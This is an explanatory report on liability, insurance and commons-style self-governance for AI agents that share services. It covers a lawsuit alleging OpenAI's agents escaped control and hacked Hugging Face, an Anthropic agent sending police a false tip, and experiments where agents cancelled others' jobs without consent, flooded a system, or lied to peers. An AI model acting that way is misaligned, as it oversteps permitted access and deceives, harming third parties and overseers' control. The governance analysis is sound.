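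The AI company and the start-up can also shift costs through the price of the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies a model to several competing firms, and finds that the supplier may spend too little on safety. Suppose an improvement costs the supplier £60,000 and saves ten firms £10,000 each. If the supplier can capture only half of the savings through higher fees, it would receive £50,000, less than the improvement costs, so it does not make it. Tsoy finds similar results when the supplier is liable for accidents. A minimum safety standard raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers routine errors, not catastrophes, and counts only harm that costs the firms money. For an outsider such as the repository, how the companies divide the costs matters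 less than whether someone in the supply chain pays for the harm.

### When no single agent caused the harm

As in the earlier example, suppose 150 agents each send 100 requests a second to a service that fails above 10,000. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the but-for test. If any one of these agents had sent nothing, the service would still have received 14,900 requests a second and failed. Strictly applied, the test therefore makes nobody liable.

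Blaming the 101st agent to arrive doesn't help. It took the service over its limit, but once the 102nd had arrived, the service would still have failed without the 101st. The but-for test also gives odd results when one principal runs several agents. A principal with 50 of the 150 agents is a but-for cause, because the service would not have failed without them, but a principal with 49 is not. A large firm could therefore avoid liability by splitting its agents among subsidiaries.

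Suppose 150 agents each send 100 requests a second to a service that crashes when it receives more than 10,000 a second. When two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, American courts allowed the owner to recover damages, although neither fire was necessary. But one agent's requests, unlike either fire, are harmless alone. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, which asks whether the defendant's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Any 101 agents are enough to crash the service and 100 are not, so each agent is a necessary part of some sufficient group, and all 150 count as causes under Wright's test.

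That leaves the question of how much each should pay. Suppose the failure costs the service £150,000 and every agent has a different principal. Under liability by share, each principal owes only its own part, or £1,000. Another option is a common fund, which collects a levy from everyone who runs agents and compensates the service. The choice matters most if 60 of the principals are bankrupt or unknown:

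| Rule | All 150 principals can pay | Only 90 are known and can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The service recovers £150,000, and each principal ends up paying £1,000 | The service recovers £150,000, and each of the 90 ends up paying about £1,667 |
| Liability by share | The service recovers £150,000, and each principal pays £1,000 | The service recovers £90,000 and bears the other £60,000 itself |
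| Common fund | The fund pays £150,000 | The fund pays £150,000, partly with money from people whose agents were not involved |

Joint liability is hard on a solvent defendant. A bank whose agent sent less than 1% of the requests could receive a claim for the whole £150,000, then have to pursue 149 strangers for £1,000 each. Suing them would cost more than the bank recovered. Some careful firms might therefore decide not to run agents.

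California's Supreme Court adopted a form of liability by share in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to claim from manufacturers in proportion to market share. A service with good logs could divide liability more accurately, because it could count each agent's requests. But it would still bear the losses caused by agents whose principals it could not trace.

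A fund deals best with missing defendants. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. But a flat levy does nothing to encourage restraint. A levy on each request would, but it would be much like a price, which the service could have charged directly. When the failure comes from overuse, the service can also prevent it more easily than 150 strangers who don't know about each other, because it can cap total use.

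### Liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly includes software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Austria, at least, seems likely to be late. Its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

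A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If the AI model inside the agent caused the defect, the model's developer may be liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company. Neither can exclude this liability by contract.

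Several provisions help claimants who would struggle to prove what an agent did. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. An outsider's contribution does not reduce the company's liability, so the maker of an agent with a security defect couldn't owe less because someone else hijacked it. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it. An agent that works safely alone but predictably fails around other common agents might therefore be defective.

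But the directive offers little to those who run shared infrastructure, because only natural persons can claim. It also excludes property used only for work, and data used for work. If an agent wiped a server that held a family's photographs and a company's accounts, only the family could claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses either. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent makes. Businesses must rely on contracts and national laws, such as negligence law.

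The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap here because it exempts manufacturers that have neither sold a product nor put it into service. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

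Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act, which sets safety duties for AI companies, is enough. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has taken the same view, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). However, fines under the AI Act would not compensate victims.

### Liability in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has prevented people who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The law firm Baker Botts describes the California section as narrow. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Each of the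 150 principals could therefore still rely on the causation problem.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares.

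Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the court agreed, its finding could also help victims who sue for negligence. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not ruled on these allegations.

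The suit aims mostly to change OpenAI's conduct. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The court could count violations in other ways, and surrendering the profits could cost far more.

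Two proposals in Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of agents to face criminal and civil liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). For now, much about liability is uncertain. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity decided who "accesses" a computer but did not settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

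Support for strict liability has grown since the break-ins, but Kahn warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI. A developer that gives a model away earns no money from its users to pay for the accidents they cause. Kahn adds that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the agents itself.

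### When liability fails

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay after an accident with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works better when the parties understand their own risks better than a regulator does. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas regulators supervise everyone. Regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or would probably never be sued. Shavell concluded that a society often needs both.

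Developers and deployers know a great deal about their own agents, but they can miss a lot. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Deployers also cannot see how many other agents are about to use the same service.

Many harms would also never lead to a lawsuit. Kahn describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only then found the incidents in its logs. The tip had gone to spam and the applications were incomplete, so there was hardly any loss to sue over. If an agent costs 10,000 people £5 each, the total loss is £50,000, but few will sue for £5.

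Liability is therefore most useful when a solvent company's agent does serious damage that the victim can trace to the company. It is much weaker against overuse by many small users and against disasters that cost more than the responsible party owns.

### How insurance could reduce harm

Suppose a start-up with £1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing £100 million of damage. The expected harm is £100,000 a year, but the start-up is what lawyers call judgment-proof. It can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only £1,000. A precaution that costs £20,000 and halves the risk would prevent £50,000 of expected harm but save the start-up only £500.

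If the start-up had to insure against the full £100 million, an insurer that could check whether it had taken the precaution would cut the premium from about £100,000 to £50,000, so the start-up would spend the £20,000. But if the insurer couldn't check, the premium would stay the same and the start-up would gain nothing from being careful. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the accidents.

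*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers try to overcome moral hazard. They leave the customer to pay part of each loss, set premiums by risk, monitor behaviour and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. Some insurers have also funded safety research. But others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

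Insurers have barely begun to price the risks of AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, so nobody has priced it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies.

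Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents are changing too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose using regular tests of each agent instead. They point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Agent identifiers and access conditions lack a strict certifier, and insurers could help fill that role because an insurer that approves an unsafe agent has to pay for the consequences. The proposal also serves insurers' interests, and several of the paper's authors are insurers.

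### Losses that come all at once

Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of a £1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all the deployers can expect about 100 losses a year and will almost never see more than 130. An annual premium of £13,000 from each deployer would cover the claims in nearly every year.

Now suppose that every deployer relies on the same AI model, which again has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they all suffer the loss if it fails. The average cost is still £100 million a year. But in most years there are no claims, and when the model fails, the claims come to £10 billion, about 77 times the year's premiums.

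Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these providers for as long as such losses remain uninsurable. This would help keep insurers solvent, but deployers would have no cover for the shared failures that worry Nagaraj and Lee.

Insurers may also withdraw together after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance collapsed, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. For extreme AI losses, Trout and colleagues suggest government guarantees, a mutual insurer owned by the major developers, or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs. A government guarantee creates its own moral hazard, because developers who expect taxpayers to cover the worst losses have less reason to prevent them.

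### When to make insurance compulsory

Trout concludes that insurance can do most to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers harmed by a company's product can take their business elsewhere, but outsiders can't put that pressure on the company. Founders also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Damage to shared infrastructure is often a catastrophe of this kind.

Trout thinks an insurance mandate should apply to catastrophic risks and encourage developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, rather than require everyone to buy a little cover. Members of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so they have a reason to check each other's safety. The mandate would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because the risk never leaves the company.

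Trout bases these conclusions on economic theory and on other industries, since insurance for AI agents is too new to provide much evidence. Trout also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from such insurance. The mandate would cover a few large developers but not a hobbyist whose agent, run from home, damages a repository. To reach hobbyists, operators could make insurance a condition of access, but that would exclude people who could not afford it.

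### Legal personhood

Another proposal is to make agents legal persons, so they could own money and pay for the harm they do. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider this status for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year.

The main worry is that owners would use their agents to avoid liability. Companies already give their owners some protection from it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. If agents were legal persons, a deployer could divide its business in the same way among 10,000 agents that hold £50 each.

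The law could require every agent to carry insurance without making agents legal persons, because deployers can buy the insurance. Blycha and colleagues would instead register each agent as a legal object, rather like a car, and tie it to at least one identified legal person.

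## The case for rules made by the participants

Courts, insurers and operators impose rules on the people who run agents. Another view is that the people who share a resource should write its rules, because they know how much use it can sustain and have to live with the results.

This view owes most to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom was answering the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding cows. If Hardin was right, the only remedies are private ownership and control from above.

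*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out Ostrom's reply to Hardin, who had described a pasture open to anyone and without rules. Many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems belong to particular communities that make and enforce their own rules, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily tell who was breaking it.

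### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight features that lasting arrangements tend to share. Six of them translate fairly directly to companies whose agents use, say, the same public store of software components:

| Principle | What it could mean for the store |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Everyone knows which companies may use the store and which agents belong to each |
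| Rules fitted to local conditions | Limits are looser at quiet hours, and the heaviest users contribute most to the costs |
| Monitoring | The members, or someone who answers to them, can see how much each company uses |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a warning, a second brings slower service, and exclusion comes last |
| Cheap dispute resolution | A company that disputes its usage figures gets a decision in days, without a lawsuit |
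| Nested bodies | Each company manages its own agents, the members set the store's limits, and a federation of stores deals with attacks on several at once |

Ostrom also found that the people affected by the rules could usually help change them, and that governments did not challenge their right to organise. Participants' power to change the rules separates this approach from conditions of access. Maven Central's lengthening blocks are graduated sanctions, but Sonatype sets them. Wikipedia is closer to Ostrom's model because its volunteers decide which bots to exempt from the limits.

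Mild first penalties suit agents, because a sudden flood of requests often comes from a fault that the owner will fix once told. But the principles describe what successful communities had in common, which doesn't prove that a new group will succeed by copying them.

### Polycentric governance in open environments

For the open internet, where nobody can call users together the way a store's operator can, Reid and colleagues turn to polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies make rules within one domain. A participating agent must be able to connect to infrastructure it trusts, find other agents that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do.

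Suppose a purchasing agent meets an agent from a supplier it doesn't know. It could check the supplier's credentials with a registry, its past dealings with an independent reputation service, and the signature on its pricing tool with the tool's publisher. None of these bodies has authority over the others, and the purchasing agent can decline the deal if a check fails.

Parts of this already exist on a small scale. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry distributed across many institutions that would record agents' accuracy, their punctuality and the number of incidents they have caused. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents have published their own conventions for contact with outside agents and revised them when those agents had trouble.

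Reputation is the weakest part. If scores come from agents' reports about each other, one party with many identities can praise itself. Language models that summarise such reports tend to give praise too much weight. Agents with good reputations also attract more business, which improves their reputations further, whatever the quality of their work. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists false identities and rewards people for reporting bad experiences.

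Every deployer would benefit from a trusted registry, so each has a reason to wait for others to pay for it. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be the best candidate to set up agent identity, but none has taken on the job. Self-government may therefore need outside help to get started. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the companies that provide agents may not agree on common standards or keep to them. In the meantime, Reid and colleagues advise firms to keep their agents on trusted infrastructure.

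### What the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, brought 40 experts together in Paris to discuss how to govern interacting agents. The resulting memo came out in September. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists five areas for action:

- **Identify:** create standard agent identifiers and registries of models.
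- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or manipulate each other.
- **Monitor:** watch for problems continuously, and contain them automatically at the speed at which agents work.
- **Report:** share news of incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward good behaviour.

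The memo asks developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators to work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) lists who should do what as a topic for a seminar on 10 September. Only governments can change liability law, and as large customers they could refuse to buy agents that have not been through joint tests. Companies would have to enter their agents in those tests and report their own incidents, though competitors and courts might use the reports against them.

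In Ostrom's terms, identification would show who the members are, while testing and reporting would help with monitoring. All three would be useful no matter who wrote the rules.

### GovSim and agents that write their own laws

Agents might also make rules for themselves. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even well-behaved agents can exhaust a shared codebase or database, so people must design the institutions around them. They think people should have a say in the values of those institutions for as long as they bear the consequences.

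Researchers have tested agents' ability to share since 2024, when *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues) introduced a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, shared a fishery, a pasture or a river that they could pollute. They had to take enough for themselves without destroying the resource, and they could talk to each other. All but the most powerful models failed, and even the best model's agents kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was essential to success.

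One explanation is that the agents did not foresee the long-term effects of their choices. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a remedy, a prompt that tells agents how much they can take before the resource shrinks and what will happen if everyone takes more. In the original study, agents that reasoned this way did considerably better.

GovSim's agents could make promises but not binding rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let them write laws as short computer programs. After each catch, the agents discussed what to do and proposed laws. Software tested the proposals on a copy of the fishery. Any law that won a majority vote then ran automatically every round. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move fish between agents or expel a member.

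The lake held up to 100 fish. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could take 50 a round indefinitely. Each of the five agents needed seven fish a round, or 35 in total, and starved if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm ran eight models five times each with lawmaking and five times each without, and counted the runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving. There were 30 such runs out of 40 with lawmaking and 21 out of 40 without. The difference could be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made.

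Lawmaking did not help when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of 28 a round, exactly enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 communities with lawmaking avoided starvation, and none of those without it did. The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely agreed to do it. Across all the lakes, they passed 35% of proposed catch caps but only 1.6% of proposed expulsions whose test run identified an agent to expel.

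Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version:

| Change | Communities that avoided starvation |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 6 of 40 |
| Agents reason at length before deciding | 11 of 40 |
| The community starts with 100 fish in reserve | 11 of 40 |

The reserve nearly always worked without expulsions. At the lake's final capacity, the community was seven fish short each round, so the reserve of 100 fish could cover about 14 rounds, more than the whole game lasted. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and most communities failed anyway.

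The wording of the ballot also affected the vote. In a separate test, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, but 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters evidently understood that the delayed law would remove someone, because they mentioned the removal when they explained their votes. For companies that share a service, this suggests agreeing on penalties before anyone knows who will incur them, but also that agents may approve a harsh rule too readily when they don't know whom it will harm.

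### Unequal power

The members of Rehm's communities had equal rights, but a large platform and a hobbyist do not. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues had run with people. Four agents shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and whatever they left doubled, up to the original amount. For every $3 an agent took, it gained one point, but each of the four, including the taker, lost three-quarters of a point from their shares of what remained. The taker gained a quarter of a point overall that round, and the other three together lost two and a quarter.

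In the equal version, all four agents chose at once and could take up to $30 each. Borah then gave one agent more power in three ways. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. In the third version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

Across 11 models, with five runs of each version, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. GPT-5's agents kept the pool going in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Ignorance was not the main problem, since GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question in a test on how much an agent could sustainably take, yet its pool collapsed in the first round or two whenever there was a king.

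Borah's agents could not talk to or punish each other, so the experiment shows the effects of unequal power without Ostrom's institutions. It did not test whether those institutions could restrain a king. An operator such as Amazon resembles the king in some ways, since it sees everyone's requests and can serve its own agent first. But it also owns the shop and loses money if the shop fails.

### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

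*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make selfish agents cooperate. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent therefore gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

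The four mechanisms change this in different ways:

- **Repetition:** the agents keep meeting the same partner and remember what it did.
- **Reputation:** they meet a new partner each round and can see its record.
- **Mediation:** they can let a mediator choose for them. For example, it could cooperate if both agents use it and otherwise defect.
- **Contracts:** they can agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

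For mediation and contracts, the agents themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. The scores below run from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
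| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked best at first, partly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use the mediator. Competition between models made matters worse without a mechanism, but it almost eliminated defection under the three mechanisms where Tewolde and colleagues could test it. This is encouraging because it means cooperation need not depend on every developer building a generous agent.

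However, the software carried out every contract and never made a mistake. A real agent might refuse to pay, and its partner would then need a court or a deposit. The games also had only two or three players.

Reputation performed worst, although it is the mechanism best suited to strangers on the internet. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. If agents on the open internet behaved this way, an agent with a good record could get more cooperation by switching to a new name.

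### Can Ostrom's principles work for agents?

The communities Ostrom studied were mostly small and stable, and their members knew each other. A villager who overgrazed the pasture would face the same neighbours next year, whereas an agent can disappear after a few seconds and return under another name.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters whether agents can recognise a partner that has cheated. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, as in CoopEval, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Steady cooperation is then worth 10 points to each party and steady defection 5. An agent that cheats gets 3 points in that round. If its partners recognise it afterwards and defect for good, its expected total is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, less than it would get by cooperating. If it can return as a trusted newcomer, its expected total rises to 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, more than it would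 get by cooperating. With these numbers, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of recognition is below 25%. Partners could protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but honest newcomers would suffer too.

Agents can exhaust a service before its users can meet to discuss it, so the users would have to agree on rules in advance and let software apply them, as with Rehm's laws. Votes would also have to belong to owners rather than agents, or one owner could decide the result by creating many agents (a Sybil attack).

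The best reply to these objections is that the participants who need to cooperate are firms, which are far fewer than agents and last longer. A cloud company cannot easily abandon its name after breaking an agreement, and it can sign contracts that courts will enforce. A few companies supply most of the models, so an agreement among a small group could cover much of the market. CoopEval's stronger results were for repeated dealings and contracts, which fit firms better than anonymous agents.

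The reply works only if others can trace agents to the firms behind them, and only for firms that want to take part. The owners of the disguised bots that overran kernel.org would not have helped make rules. Ostrom's villagers could keep outsiders off their land themselves, but the users of a public website need its operator to keep outsiders out. Even reputable firms may agree on a standard and then not follow it, as has happened with network operators' voluntary norms.

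A small group of firms may also write rules that suit itself. Hobbyists and start-ups would have to follow limits they had no part in setting, contrary to Ostrom's principle that those affected by the rules should be able to change them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can turn into collusion at other people's expense, and so can cooperation between their owners. Competition authorities may be suspicious when rivals meet to decide how much of a service each may use, so firms might need legal permission to cooperate. A government could grant it on condition that smaller users get a vote.

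## Does the harm come from faulty agents or from their interaction?

Testing, identification and liability all depend on finding an agent that is at fault. If such agents cause most of the harm, these measures could prevent much of it. But if most of the harm comes from agents that would each pass a reasonable test, there is nobody to exclude or sue, and someone has to manage the system as a whole, for example by capping total use.

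One test is whether replacing a single agent with a better one would have prevented the harm. If an agent deletes the files in a shared repository, the fault lies with that agent, because a better one would have left them alone. But when 150 agents overload a service that can handle 100, the harm comes from their interaction, since the service would still be overloaded if one of them were replaced. Many cases fall in between, because behavior that is harmless in one agent can do damage when thousands share it.

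### One agent per user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who compete for one resource. In the first, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the second, a single agent, called the coordinator, served everyone. Both used the same AI model, and that model could handle each request alone, so any gap in performance probably reflects poor coordination rather than lack of skill. The experiment covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs of each scenario.

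For Anthropic's Opus 5, separate agents did worse in all four settings:

| What people shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research lab's overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible plan | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for adding code to a project before a deadline | Value of code added, compared with the best possible plan | 81% | 92% |
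| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| A group food order or booking | One person's special request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | |

In the lab, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the group grew from four agents to 16. Agents running OpenAI's models or Alibaba's Qwen models interfered too much, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference, though most people would not accept it from a colleague's agent.

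Different parties control the remedies that worked. In the clinic, better instructions to each agent raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. A developer or deployer could write those instructions, so the clinic's problem came largely from faulty agents.

In the group bookings, agents often placed the order too early. A special request had reached the ordering agent's inbox in at least 94% of runs, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun unchanged. The operator of the booking site would have to install that check.

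In the lab, adding a lead agent to set priorities and direct the others improved results for both Claude models at every group size. Colleagues can agree on a leader, but strangers who use the same public website usually cannot. They are even less likely to hand all their requests to one coordinator, especially if they work for rival companies.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, choose between two identical roads every day. If n of N travellers take a road, the journey lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split therefore gives everyone a 60-minute journey, and a road that everyone takes needs 100 minutes. The agents remembered their own last five journeys, and most groups also received a daily message:

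| Daily message | Average journey |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents took the same road to avoid a rush to the other road that never happened. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, the journey took each of the 47 agents 95.2 minutes. Any one of them could have cut its journey to 26.4 minutes by switching roads, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

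Each agent was making a bad choice, yet an ordinary test might not have revealed it. Ezaki and colleagues also put agents in groups of 20 with people, and gave everyone the warning:

| Agents in the group | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

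With five agents, their habit did almost no harm because people took the other road. A developer who tested the agents in that group would have concluded that they were fine. With 15 agents, there were too few people to balance them. Groups made up entirely of people averaged about 62 minutes despite the warning. One likely reason is that some people nearly always followed the tip while others nearly always avoided it.

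This kind of harm may be easier to correct than overuse. An agent that switched to the empty road would save its own user more than an hour, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem if they notice it. With overuse, an agent that uses less of a shared resource leaves more for its rivals.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a related experiment in which the harm from crowding is easier to calculate. Agents had to finish jobs on two servers before a deadline. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. With nine jobs left and one round to go, every agent saw a record showing that A had completed a job.

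The best division would have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, which completed six and left B idle. Google's Gemini model sent too many to B instead and completed 4.9 on average. If n jobs remain, the servers can complete a and b jobs per round, and h rounds are left, the number of jobs lost when everyone chooses A is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

Here the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs left, or with a second round, the loss is zero. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, and its losses matched the formula in all four versions tested. So the same herd behaviour is harmless when there is enough spare capacity or time.

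Telling two of the models how many agents were waiting did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, the averages were 5.1 and 5.5. An operator could spread demand by giving agents different information, but not reliably, because two other models hardly responded to the numbers.

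Similar agents can also flood a service. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Checking often is a sensible way for one agent to get a place in a queue, so the harm here comes almost entirely from the agents' interaction, and a rate limit would address it directly.

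### Does variety help when capacity is scarce?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether using different models remedies herding depends on capacity relative to population. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Groups of varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest group did when it had room for less than about half the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it had room for clearly more than half.

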